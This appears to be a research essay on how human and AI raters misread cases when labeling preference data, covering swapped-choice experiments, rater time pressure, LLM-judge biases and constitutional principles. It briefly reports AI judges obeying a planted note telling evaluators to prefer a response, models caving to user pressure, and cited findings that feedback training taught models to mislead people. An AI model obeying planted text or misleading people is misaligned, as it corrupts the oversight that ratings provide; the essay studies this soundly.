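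Factual errors affected overall scores much less than refusals did. Raters may have noticed the errors and not minded them much, which would reflect their values, or they may not have noticed them. The scores alone are not enough to tell which, but crowdworkers missed errors in the other experiment, which suggests that failing to notice is at least part of the explanation.

The models in these experiments date from 2023, so the size of the effect may be different now, but later evidence points the same way. Customers were happy with the shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings until they found out what they had bought, and *Aligning to Illusions* cites work in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people.

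### Missing knowledge

An answer's confident tone probably matters most when raters have no other way to judge it. In 2023, contractors who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard told Bloomberg that they had to assess answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise (OSNews, *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*). A rater who doesn't know the right dose can look it up, if there is time, or go by how the answer sounds. Going by the sound is faster, and nobody can tell from the label which method the rater used.

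Knowledge of a culture or a dialect is harder to look up, because raters who lack it may not realize that anything is missing. Suppose a British user asks for an email proposing that a committee table a motion on Monday. In Britain, tabling a motion means putting it up for discussion, but in the United States it means putting it off. Five American raters could all read the request twice, take "table" in the American sense, and mark down the correct email.

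Studies of how raters read are badly suited to measuring gaps in what raters know. PreferRead and the experiments on assertiveness used only native English speakers, who are not necessarily familiar with every kind of English. The gaps are presumably larger for slang, religious customs or local politics than for committee procedure, but that is a guess.

### Swapped choices

A developer might ask raters to explain their choices to check whether they understood the cases. The human experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* shows how little such explanations can prove. It adapts the face-swapping experiments described earlier to AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of short responses. After ten of their choices, they saw a new page with a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked why. On four of those ten pages, the response shown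 was the one they had rejected.

Of the 200 swaps, participants objected to 18. The other 91% passed without complaint, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" and picked the one about the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky and came to be associated with the Devil. The page then showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and singled out the part about brightness. (The paper counts factual errors in it. "Lucifer" was in fact a Latin name for Venus, so the more obvious fault is that the answer never explains the connection with the Devil.)

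The participants had made their choices before anything was swapped, so the swap did not affect the labels, and the 91% is not a rate of misreading. The failure came later, and the reasons people wrote suggest that it had several causes.

| What the written reason matched | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this wasn't their choice | 18 | 9% |
| The response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
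| The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Neither, only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

Weak memory could explain the 42 cases like the "morning star" one, where people defended the text in front of them. It doesn't explain the 69 where people described the response they had actually chosen, because they remembered something of their choice. They may have written from memory without reading the new page carefully. In that case, they would have misread the page that asked for their reason, not the comparison.

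Participants may also have trusted the website when it showed the response as the one they had selected, and paid participants have little to gain by disputing it. The count includes only explicit objections, so anyone who noticed the swap but kept quiet was recorded as not noticing. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of them may have realized only when the questionnaire prompted them, but the true rate of not noticing is probably below 91%.

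Some participants may also have had no strong preference to defend. Their original choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance, so many of the pairs were probably close. A person can understand two similar answers and soon forget which one they slightly preferred. Showing the pair again and asking for a new choice would help separate this explanation from the others. So would keeping both responses on the screen, as professional rating tools often do, because participants would then have little to remember.

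Whatever the explanation, a reviewer who saw only the "morning star" participant's reason and the response the participant praised would take them as evidence that the participant had read carefully.

### Time, training and unclear targets

People who rate for a living often can't read at their own pace, the way volunteers in a study usually can. According to *How is data work for AI counted*, published by the German political foundation FES, the AI company and its supplier agree on an average handling time for each type of task, which determines the deadlines. A deadline based on an average is too short for an unusually long case, so raters have to hurry most in long conversations, where skimming is most likely to miss something.

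The best survey evidence on time pressure comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, for which the Communications Workers of America, a union, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet average task times, and more than half of that group felt the times were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for lack of time. A former worker for the company Outlier described having five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. On some projects, a task expired when its time ran out, and the worker wasn't paid for it.

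Raters for Google have given similar accounts. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that one rater's time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 for responses of about 500 words each, including fact-checking. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces the article. At the pace of PreferRead's raters, about a third of a second per word, reading two such responses once would take five to six minutes, leaving less than ten to read the prompt, check the facts and decide. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes Bloomberg's finding, two years earlier, that some Bard raters had as little as three minutes.

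Many workers also don't know exactly what their employers want. In the union's survey, 87% regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. One worker complained of having work rejected without explanation. A rater who misunderstands an instruction and isn't told why their work was rejected may keep misunderstanding it, or may learn to imitate whatever passes review.

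Review doesn't always correct mistakes. The Communications Workers of America report describes how someone without business expertise marked down a response by an Outlier worker who had it. Managers preferred that the worker raise their average by doing more tasks rather than appeal. If the worker's account is right, the process overrode an informed judgment with that of someone who lacked the relevant knowledge.

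This survey is weaker evidence about errors in labels than about working conditions. A union has an interest in the answers, and the sample includes people who rate search results or do other data work. The survey shows that many raters have a reason to skim, but it didn't compare hurried labels with unhurried ones, so it doesn't show how many labels are wrong because of skimming.

### Raters who let AI do the work

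A rater who is short of time can also ask a chatbot to do the reading. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* had already described this problem in 2023 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Researchers estimated that year that AI had done between 33% and 46% of the crowd work they examined, according to Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI*.

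Contractors' use of AI to do their work has since reached OpenAI's own projects. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), Cox spoke to three anonymous contractors. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of the three admitted doing so and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies such contractors, said it prohibits the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches. There is no reliable count of how many people do it, though one contractor spoke of "tons" caught in a group of thousands.

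Reviewers checking whether contractors used AI may not use AI detectors, which the internal instructions describe as unreliable, and may not use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. They look for repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes, and work that comes back very quickly. Most of those signs appear only in writing, so they may expose a contractor who writes a critique with AI but not one who uses it to choose between A and B. That contractor can also hide how quickly the choice was made by waiting a few minutes before clicking.

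A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing responses at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Neither practice is a misreading of the case. Random picks are the kind of noise that the usual formulas allow for, and a rater has to understand the case fairly well to pick the worst response on purpose.

Labels that come from a chatbot are harder to classify. The chatbot might do better than a tired person, since it may well use the message about the video game that the person would have skimmed past. But developers collect several human labels partly so that one person's mistake won't determine the final label. If three raters paste the same conversation into the same model, and the model mistakes the game for a murder plot, the dataset will appear to show three people agreeing independently.

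## How AI raters misread cases and principles

An AI rater may also treat the question about the king as a murder plot, even though it has no deadline, gains nothing by skimming, and receives the whole conversation, including the opening message about the video game. A message can be in the input without affecting the verdict. Constitutional feedback adds a written principle to interpret, so a rater can understand the conversation and still misinterpret what the principle requires.

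### Errors and biases

Researchers usually call an AI rater a "judge", and much of their work is about its biases, such as favoring long responses. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, argue that some of this work mislabels plain errors as biases. Let $Q(I,R)$ be how well response $R$ does the task that instruction $I$ sets. Let $Z$ stand for features of a response that are irrelevant to the task, such as its tone, and $C$ for the circumstances of the comparison, such as which response comes first. A rater's verdict $J$ is then

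$$J(I,\mathcal{R},C) = f\big(\{Q(I,R_i)\},\ \{Z_i\},\ C\big)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of responses. An ideal rater's verdict depends only on $Q$. A rater is biased if changing $Z$ or $C$ systematically changes its verdict while $Q$ stays the same. It makes an error if it gets $Q$ itself wrong, through a lack of knowledge or a failure of reasoning.

In one example, a user asks what someone meant by "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there." The better response explains that the awkward silence continued, while the worse one says that the person tried to start a conversation. A rater that prefers the worse response has missed that it reverses the sentence's meaning, which can happen even if the response's length and layout had no influence on the rater.

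Most misreadings are errors in this sense, but errors also include failures of basic knowledge, such as accepting that the square root of 36 is 7. A few of the 12 biases the paper lists seem to work through a false belief about the case. In "superficial reflection", a line such as "wait, let me think about it" appears between two answers, and the rater favors the second because it mistakes the two for one writer changing their mind. Position bias, the habit of picking whichever response comes first or last, doesn't require a false belief.

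Zhou and colleagues count only cases that the rater judged correctly before they added the irrelevant feature. This sensibly keeps errors out of their measure of bias, but it also excludes every case that the rater misread from the start. A rater could therefore do well on such a benchmark and still misread cases often.

### Ways to misread a case

A request for how to poison the king in a game can illustrate most of the mistakes AI raters make. Response A explains how to do it, and response B refuses.

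| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Misdescribing a response | The rater writes that A names a real poison and a dose |
| Inventing a flaw | The rater faults A for contradicting itself, which it doesn't |
| Changing the task | Asked which response is more helpful, the rater picks the one it finds safer |
| Confusing speakers | The rater attributes to the user a remark about assassins that the assistant made |
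| Obeying text inside a response | B ends with a note that evaluators should prefer it, and the rater does |
| Losing track of a long record | After hundreds of messages, the rater no longer takes the game into account |

In a transcript in *Aligning to Illusions*, the model DeepSeek-V3 both misdescribes a response and invents a flaw. It first preferred response B because B steered the discussion towards practical steps, and it called A vague and repetitive. When the experimenter then thanked it for preferring A, it described A as specific and focused, and faulted B for a confusing tangent. The responses hadn't changed, so at least one of its descriptions of each must have been badly wrong.

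When Pitis and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to favor poor responses and it picked the better one anyway, it had often changed the task. In superficial reflection, the rater confuses one speaker with another. Zhou and colleagues' list also includes the "bandwagon" bias, in which a line claiming that 90% of people prefer one response sways the rater. This resembles obeying planted text but is milder. The rater has a false belief about the case if it believes the line, but only a bad habit if it follows the crowd regardless.

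Long records are hard to judge because facts in them change. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, 2026) tests the memory of AI assistants with conversations averaging about 340,000 characters. Some questions concern information that the user later corrected or asked the assistant to forget. A rater judging the end of such a conversation has to keep track of the same changes. Similarly, a rater reading the record of an AI agent's work has to notice, for example, that a test that failed early on passed after a later fix.

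Evidence on how AI raters read agents' records is fairly encouraging so far. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of everyday encounters between robots and people, uses an AI rater to check what happened in an episode against a list of criteria. The rater matched the majority of three human annotators on about 90% of the sampled criteria, roughly as often as the humans matched one another. It also reproduced all its original outcomes when the researchers reran it on 273 episodes. This shows that the rater is consistent, but it could still be repeating the same mistakes.

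### How often it happens

Today's best models rarely fail at basic reading. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

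A rater usually judges a comparison once, so the single-try figure is the better guide to one label. The lower figure matters to a developer who wants to rely on a rater for every case of one kind. Both probably overstate how often these models misread a simple chat. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that it would be surprising to see a frontier model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. But answering an easy question is also easier than comparing two long responses.

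Wording can affect whether a model answers even an easy question correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested models on several formulations of the same questions. In a set of school-level math problems, the median model failed at least one alternative formulation of 18% of the problems it had solved as first written. The figure ranged from 8% to 82% across models. A rater this sensitive to phrasing might understand one gamer and misread another who described the same game differently.

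Studies of AI raters find higher error rates, though on harder material. In *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a rater sees an instruction, a response and a single criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The best models reached about 90% on the easier items, but on the harder ones GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 56%, GPT-5.1 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83%, and OpenAI's o3 85%.

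These rates are for disputed cases, because Pan and colleagues first discarded every item on which four AI raters agreed. The harder items are those on which the raters kept disagreeing after a closer look. AI models also supplied the reference labels, which matched human judgments on 85% of the 160 items that people checked. The result for o3 is partly circular, because o3 was one of the two models whose agreement determined the labels on the harder items. Some of the "errors" must be borderline criteria or wrong labels. Still, a rater that does little better than guessing on cases like these would produce many bad labels if developers used it on them.

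*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI raters. In the studies that compared the raters with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong, but it varied widely between tasks.

### Misread or lenient?

A rater can give a wrong score without misunderstanding anything. A teacher, for example, may notice a student's slip and choose not to deduct points. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer some help in distinguishing leniency from misunderstanding. They gave four AI raters 224 high-school students' answers to math exam problems, along with a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best rater was at least two points away from the expert's score on 26% of answers, and the worst on 49%. When a second person marked 50 of the answers, none of the scores differed from the expert's by that much.

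The researchers then looked into the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more. A model proposed the causes, and experts corrected them.

| Cause | Cases | Is it a misreading? |
|---|---|---|
| Treated an error as less serious than the expert did | 26 | Sometimes |
| Was too lenient about gaps in the logic | 20 | Usually not, if it noticed the gap |
| Got confused by unusual formatting or skipped steps | 18 | Yes |

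The answers in the last column are interpretations of the paper's descriptions, and the first row is the hardest to classify. Mao and colleagues write that the model often gave partial credit for logic that wasn't there. This was a misreading if the model treated the missing step as present, but leniency if it detected the gap and gave a point anyway. Gemini misread about 8% of the 224 answers badly enough to be two points off if only the 18 clear cases are counted, and 29% if all 64 are. The true rate lies between these figures, not counting smaller errors.

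The difference between forgiving a missing step and imagining that it is there matters more when a rater compares two responses than when it grades one. A rater that forgives missing steps will usually do so in both responses, so the better one can still win, but a rater that imagines a step in only one of them may pick the wrong winner.

All four raters also did better on answers that AI models had written in the style of students. Gemini made large errors on 13% of these answers, compared with 29% of real students' answers. This is somewhat reassuring for preference data, since the responses that raters compare usually come from models. But people write the user's side of a conversation, and a rater who misreads the user can choose the wrong label even after understanding both responses. It is unclear whether raters have as much difficulty with people's chat messages as with their handwritten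 proofs. The proofs had gone through text recognition and correction, and students' mathematics is probably harder to follow than most chats.

### Right choice, wrong reason

A rater choosing between two responses can misread the case and still pick the better one by luck. If it spots the flaw in 80% of comparisons and guesses in the rest, it will be right 90% of the time. One in nine of its correct labels will then be a lucky guess, and its accuracy alone can't show which ones.

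In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI raters on pairs of answers, one correct and one in which GPT-4o had planted a known flaw. The flaw was an invented fact, a reversed step in the logic, an overstated claim, or the omission of an important qualification. The raters judged 2,092 such pairs, and variants of them, in both orders. Most raters scored above 90% on most measures.

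The researchers also had another model check whether the explanation for each correct verdict named the relevant error or just repeated the verdict. On 245 pairs that at least one rater had gotten wrong, 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's explanations passed this check, compared with 44% for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. So Flash often chose correctly without showing that it had found what was wrong with the other answer.

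That doesn't prove Flash had missed the flaw. The raters gave only brief explanations, and a model's explanation may leave out what drove its choice. But a developer checking whether Flash understood the cases would learn little from most of its explanations.

Raters were particularly weak at catching omissions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy on the 245 pairs (90%), but it chose correctly only 59% of the time when the flaw was a missing qualification. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly on about 70% of those pairs. Raters that were good at catching invented facts tended to be worse at catching omissions. A rater can check an invented fact because it appears in the text, but an answer that recommends a drug without mentioning who shouldn't take it can look complete. The pairs were chosen because somebody had failed on them, so these percentages are a poor guide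 to how often raters miss omissions in general.

### Told they had chosen the other response

*Aligning to Illusions* repeated its swapped-choice experiment with fifteen AI raters from eight providers. Each rater judged 200 comparisons from the same public Anthropic dataset and gave its reasons. The experimenter's next message congratulated the rater on preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger.

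Nine of the fifteen models almost always objected, accepting the false choice in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33%. People had accepted far more swaps, but the comparison favors the models because they still had both responses and their own verdict in their input.

In a variant, the rater's first answer was only a label, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false choice in 52% of trials, up from 1.5%. Only four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept it, though the paper's abstract makes this sound typical. One became less likely, and six almost always objected with or without reasons. So some raters seem to have relied on their written reasons to notice the swap, while others could go back to the label or the responses.

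Open pressure swayed raters far more often than a false report did. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but called the other response much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model gave in 91% of the time. A rater can understand a case and still defer to the person it is talking to, so this result is not evidence of misreading.

The paper also found that raters accepted the false choice more often when their original preference was "weak". But it counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the dataset's human label, which doesn't mean the rater was unsure. Some of these raters may have misjudged the pair at first and then accepted a swap that happened to correct them.

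These results don't affect labels in the usual setup, where developers store the rater's first answer and nobody challenges it. They matter more when developers ask a rater to review or defend its labels. If the request mentions the wrong response or hints at the answer the developer expects, some raters will argue fluently for it.

### What a principle asks for

Suppose a principle requires responses to oppose cruelty. A user asks for a pancake recipe and gets one. One AI rater might say the response complies because it contains nothing cruel, while another might say it doesn't because it never opposes cruelty. Both have read the conversation correctly. Human raters can differ similarly over what counts as "helpful".

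He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often this happens. They took 56 principles from Anthropic's older constitution and turned each from an instruction for choosing between two responses into a requirement for one ("Your response must..."). Five open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For each conversation and principle, the researchers measured disagreement as the entropy of the verdicts:

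$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of raters who gave verdict $y$. With two possible verdicts, $D$ is 0 when all five raters agree, 0.72 when one dissents, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

The researchers first tried all 56 principles on 1,000 conversations. At least one rater dissented in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the principles, and in more than 85% for two of them, one about recognizing a right to universal equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit.

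Turning the principles into requirements probably accounts for part of this disagreement. A rater comparing two recipes can ask which does more for equality and call it a tie if neither does anything. But a rater asked whether a single recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equality has to decide whether the principle applies at all. He et al. point out that constitutional feedback never explicitly checks whether a principle applies. So the 85% figure shows how far readings can diverge, but raters choosing between two responses might disagree less.

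One of the most disputed principles, which applies to the king example, requires a response to minimize assumptions about the user that the dialogue doesn't support. It seems to favor A, since B assumes a murder plot. But raters who disagree about what counts as an unsupported assumption won't apply the principle reliably, even if they have all noticed the game.

### Guidance and rewriting

Courts have the same problem with statutes, and He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from law. One is to give the interpreter a strategy for reading the text. They wrote 12 strategies based on legal doctrine, such as reading the text narrowly or reading it broadly in light of its purpose. The five models judged 5,000 conversations against the five most disputed principles, first with no strategy and then with each of the 12.

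Disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the raters had no guidance. How much a strategy helped depended on the principle. Many strategies reduced disagreement on the principle about assumptions, but only a few did so on the one about humanity's benefit. Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings, though for some principles most of them read narrowly. The strategies would probably help less with the other 51 principles, where raters disagreed less to begin with.

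The other remedy is to reword the principles. For a different set of five principles, a small model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that lowered disagreement among 12 interpreters. A single rater model played all 12 by applying each strategy in turn. The small model worked from conversations where at least four interpreters had been in the minority, and the researchers tested the new wordings on the 5,000 conversations, which the small model had not seen.

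| Original requirement (shortened) | Revised requirement (shortened) | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
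| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

The first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty to avoid something. The pancake recipe now clearly passes, but so does a response that describes slavery without criticizing it, which arguably failed under the original wording. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but a developer who wanted models to speak up against cruelty might disagree.

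Entropy also measures only whether raters agree, so it falls to zero even when they all misunderstand a principle in the same way. He and colleagues acknowledge that rewriting a principle doesn't guarantee that it matches the rule-maker's intent. To check that, someone who knows the intent would have to label some cases.

### Graders of a specification

AI graders can still disagree when they are given a longer document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three AI graders all of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The graders judged 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models to requests that pit one value against another. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% and o3 36%.

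Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. If they had flagged responses at random at the same overall rates, they would have agreed on about 52%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the document, not from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. Both graders identified what the curriculum contained and what it left out. o3 found no false statements in it and passed it, but Claude judged that leaving out two well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy.

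The cause of another disagreement is less clear. A user asked for a bank's formula for assessing loans, and the model replied that it had no access to one but could give a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude passed the response, but o3 classified it as financial advice and flagged it for lacking a disclaimer. o3 may have read the rule about advice broadly, or it may have misread the case, since the user wanted to know how banks decide and hadn't asked what to do with any money. Asking o3 what the user wanted before showing it the rule would help to distinguish these explanations.

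How developers combine graders' verdicts can matter more than which grader they pick. On the requests where OpenAI's models differed most, all five models' responses were flagged 10% of the time if a majority of graders had to agree, and 49% of the time if one grader was enough. These requests were built to be difficult, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary ones.

Agreement can be much higher when the questions are narrow. In *AlienBench* (2026), three AI raters scored, feature by feature, how far descriptions of imaginary creatures depart from familiar life. Their agreement on the combined score was 0.91 by Krippendorff's alpha, which uses a similar scale. Raters can agree more easily on whether a creature has a listed feature than on whether an essay is objective. But breaking "be objective" into a checklist would mean deciding in advance most of what the graders disagree about.

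When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues did their study, the Model Spec was the only detailed public document of its kind. Anthropic published its long constitution later, in January 2026. Outsiders can use such documents to repeat experiments like this one. To find misreadings in actual training data, they would also need the cases that AI raters judged during training, the verdicts, and any reasons given.

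Explaining a constitution's purposes in the document itself may also help AI raters interpret unclear wording, although two raters can still disagree about a purpose. He et al. note that judges can consult the records of a law's drafting, but that constitutional feedback in its original form had nothing similar.

### Shared errors

Adding more raters helps most if they make different mistakes. Copies of the same model often make the same ones. Models from different companies are more likely to make different ones, but they learn from much of the same text, so they may still share some mistakes.

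Pan and colleagues compared four raters from several model families with human labels on 506 items. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time and wrong 3.4% of the time. Raters whose errors were independent could do better. If each got a fifth of the items wrong, all four would be right on 41% of items and all wrong on 0.16%, so only about 0.4% of their unanimous verdicts would be wrong. Independent errors would produce the actual 3.4% only if each rater were wrong about 30% of the time.

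Shared errors are a likely reason for the gap, though not the only possible one. Pan and colleagues drew the items from cases where AI raters had disagreed, so individual error rates may have been close to 30%. A few of the human labels may also be wrong.

When the four raters disagreed, a majority vote was right 69.5% of the time, while the best single rater, o3, was right 79.9% of the time. Pan and colleagues raised accuracy on these disputed items to 85.4% by having o3 and a second model, DeepSeek-R1, read the raters' explanations and keeping only the verdicts on which those two models agreed.

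Models that answer questions converge even more. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models answered 3,076 medical questions, and the answer key marked all twelve wrong on the same 107. On 94 of these (88%), at least eight models gave the same answer, compared with about 6% expected if each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random.

The models may share misreadings, or they might be reading the questions correctly while the answer keys are faulty. When the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 check the 107 keys, it judged 65 of them wrong, outdated or ambiguous. But Claude is also a language model, and if models tend to misread a question in the same way, it may have agreed with the twelve models for that reason. Only people with medical knowledge could settle how many of the 65 keys are faulty. The same doubt arises when developers use AI models to look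 for human raters' labeling errors.

The AI rater may also make the same mistakes as the policy it judges, a risk that the healthcare review raises for AI raters in medicine. Suppose the policy overlooks the video game in one of its two responses and refuses to discuss poisoning the king. A rater built from a similar model may overlook the game too and prefer the refusal. A human rater who remembered the opening message would have rated the refusal lower.

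## Tests of whether raters understood

A developer can ask a rater whether they noticed the video game. Developers and researchers do test raters, but most of the documented tests measure something else, such as general reading ability or how often raters agree with the project's staff.

| Test | What the rater does | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Answers questions about set texts before starting work | Weak reading or writing | A good reader who skims a case later |
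| Test of the instructions | Applies the guidelines to examples with known answers | A wrong idea of the task | A misreading of any other case |
| Comprehension check on the case | Answers a factual question about the case being judged | A false belief about that case | False beliefs the question doesn't cover |
| Attention check | Follows a planted order, such as ticking a box | A rater who isn't reading | A rater who reads and misunderstands |

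Only a test of whether a rater understood the case itself can show what the rater believed about it when choosing a label. A test of the instructions checks whether the rater understood what to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that raters can share values and still differ over what "helpful" or "harmless" means. A rater may therefore understand a chat perfectly but judge it by a different meaning of "helpful" than the developer intended.

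### Entry tests

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used a demanding entry test to find people who could answer questions about articles several thousand words long. Candidates from Mechanical Turk read a passage of about 3,000 words and answered ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous. To pass, they had to answer at least seven of the eight clear questions correctly, spot at least one of the ambiguous ones, and recognize at least half of the clear ones as clear. Of 148 people, 45 passed (30%). All 148 had completed more than 1,000 jobs on the site with at least 98% approved, so a good approval record seems to be weak evidence that someone reads long texts well.

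*SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) used a shorter test for a benchmark of AI tutors. Online raters with science or engineering degrees saw ten exchanges between a student and a tutor, each labeled with a type of risk to learning, and had to confirm or reject each label. They needed at least eight right answers to pass, and 24 of 33 did. Someone who guessed every answer would pass about 5% of the time, and a rater who is right 70% of the time would pass 38% of the time. A test this short therefore keeps out most guessers but still admits some fairly unreliable raters. Raters also had to match at least 80% of the reference labels in a practice round.

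*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes four tests that Meta used to choose annotators. It is the most detailed account of such tests from a large AI company, though it is now dated.

| Content | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average of 4 on the other two |
| 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80%, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
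| 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team's preferences on at least 27 |
| Writing responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

Only part of the first test measures reading, and it's unclear who took these tests. Chalkidis (2025) points out in *Decoding Alignment* that the people who wrote example answers may have taken them, but not the people who compared responses.

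### Agreement as a pass mark

Meta's third test counts how often a candidate shares the team's preferences. A low score can mean either that the candidate misread the questions or that they understood them and preferred something else. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT also relied mainly on agreement with the researchers, both on rankings and on which content was sensitive. In one academic project, five student researchers labeled a shared set of comparisons, picked 25 on which most of them agreed, and hired the 16 crowdworkers who matched their labels most often.

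This is a sensible way to hire people who will extend the designers' judgment, but it's a poor test of understanding. Suppose an entry test includes the question about the king, with response A as the right answer. A careful reader who thinks an assistant shouldn't explain undetected poisonings, even in a game, would get it wrong, while a rater who missed the game and took the user for a novelist would get it right. Coyne mentions two ways of validating labels, agreement between raters and agreement with the designers' own labels, and neither involves asking raters what they believed about the case.

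A designer can reduce the problem by choosing examples that anyone who understood would judge the same way. DeepMind tried this for its chatbot Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Raters did 5 to 10 practice tasks and saw the expert choice, with an explanation, after each one. The researchers also wrote examples whose answer should be clear to anyone who understood the task, and used data only from raters who got at least 75% of them right. The paper calls these examples comprehension checks, but they mostly test whether raters understood the task, so someone who passed could still misread a real conversation.

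Even after this screening, raters agreed on the best of three responses only 67% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44. Different values, responses of similar quality and misreadings could all have contributed to the disagreement, and the checks can't distinguish between these causes.

Practice with right answers can also change the judgments it is supposed to test. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, did this deliberately to make people's choices fit the formula used to learn from them. People compared short routes of a delivery van on a grid. Some learned to judge a route by the score so far and others by the best final score still possible, with feedback on whether each practice choice was correct. Their later choices followed whichever rule they had learned. A developer who wants to know what raters themselves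 prefer would have to teach them the facts of the task without teaching them which choices are correct.

### Checks during the work

*ConVAWG* (2026), a project on synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, used a pure attention check. Annotators saw a message instructing them to tick the box next to a quoted line, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed more than twice. A rater can pass by matching the words on the screen without understanding the dialogue. Raters who pass attention checks can still contradict themselves.

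Some attention checks require a judgment. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, raters passed the checks by marking the images "Not at all harmful". A person who saw a harm that the designers had overlooked would fail despite paying full attention. The researchers allowed for this by reviewing suspicious raters by hand to judge whether each mistake was reasonable, for instance because the rater had chosen "Unsure" or left a comment.

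QuALITY shows that a question can easily test effort without testing understanding. In one of its tasks, workers had only 45 seconds with a long article. Some questions were "catch questions" that they could answer by searching the text, such as who spoke a particular line. Workers got 83.8% of these right, where guessing would give 25%, so most were clearly trying. Under the same time limit, they answered only 48.2% of the ordinary questions correctly. A developer who checks raters with catch questions will therefore pass many people who found the right word without understanding the text.

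Some projects ask raters to explain their choices in writing. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a preference dataset whose annotators each justified every choice in ten training tasks and 28% of their choices after that. The researchers audited samples of these justifications, and over the whole project they removed more than 350 people who had failed several quality or performance checks. Such audits catch copied text and careless work, but they are weaker evidence of understanding, because people can write a convincing defense of a response they had rejected.

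Chalkidis surveyed the public documents for six model families from five companies and found that nearly all the detail about screening comes from early reports, so the big AI companies' current practices are hard to know. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contain nothing on how the companies choose or prepare raters. Anthropic's 2022 report is unusual in stating that the company didn't filter workers by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. That policy keeps workers with dissenting views, but also those who misread the cases. In recent reports, the closest thing to a check of raters' understanding on each case is the summary that OpenAI's contractors write of what the user wants.

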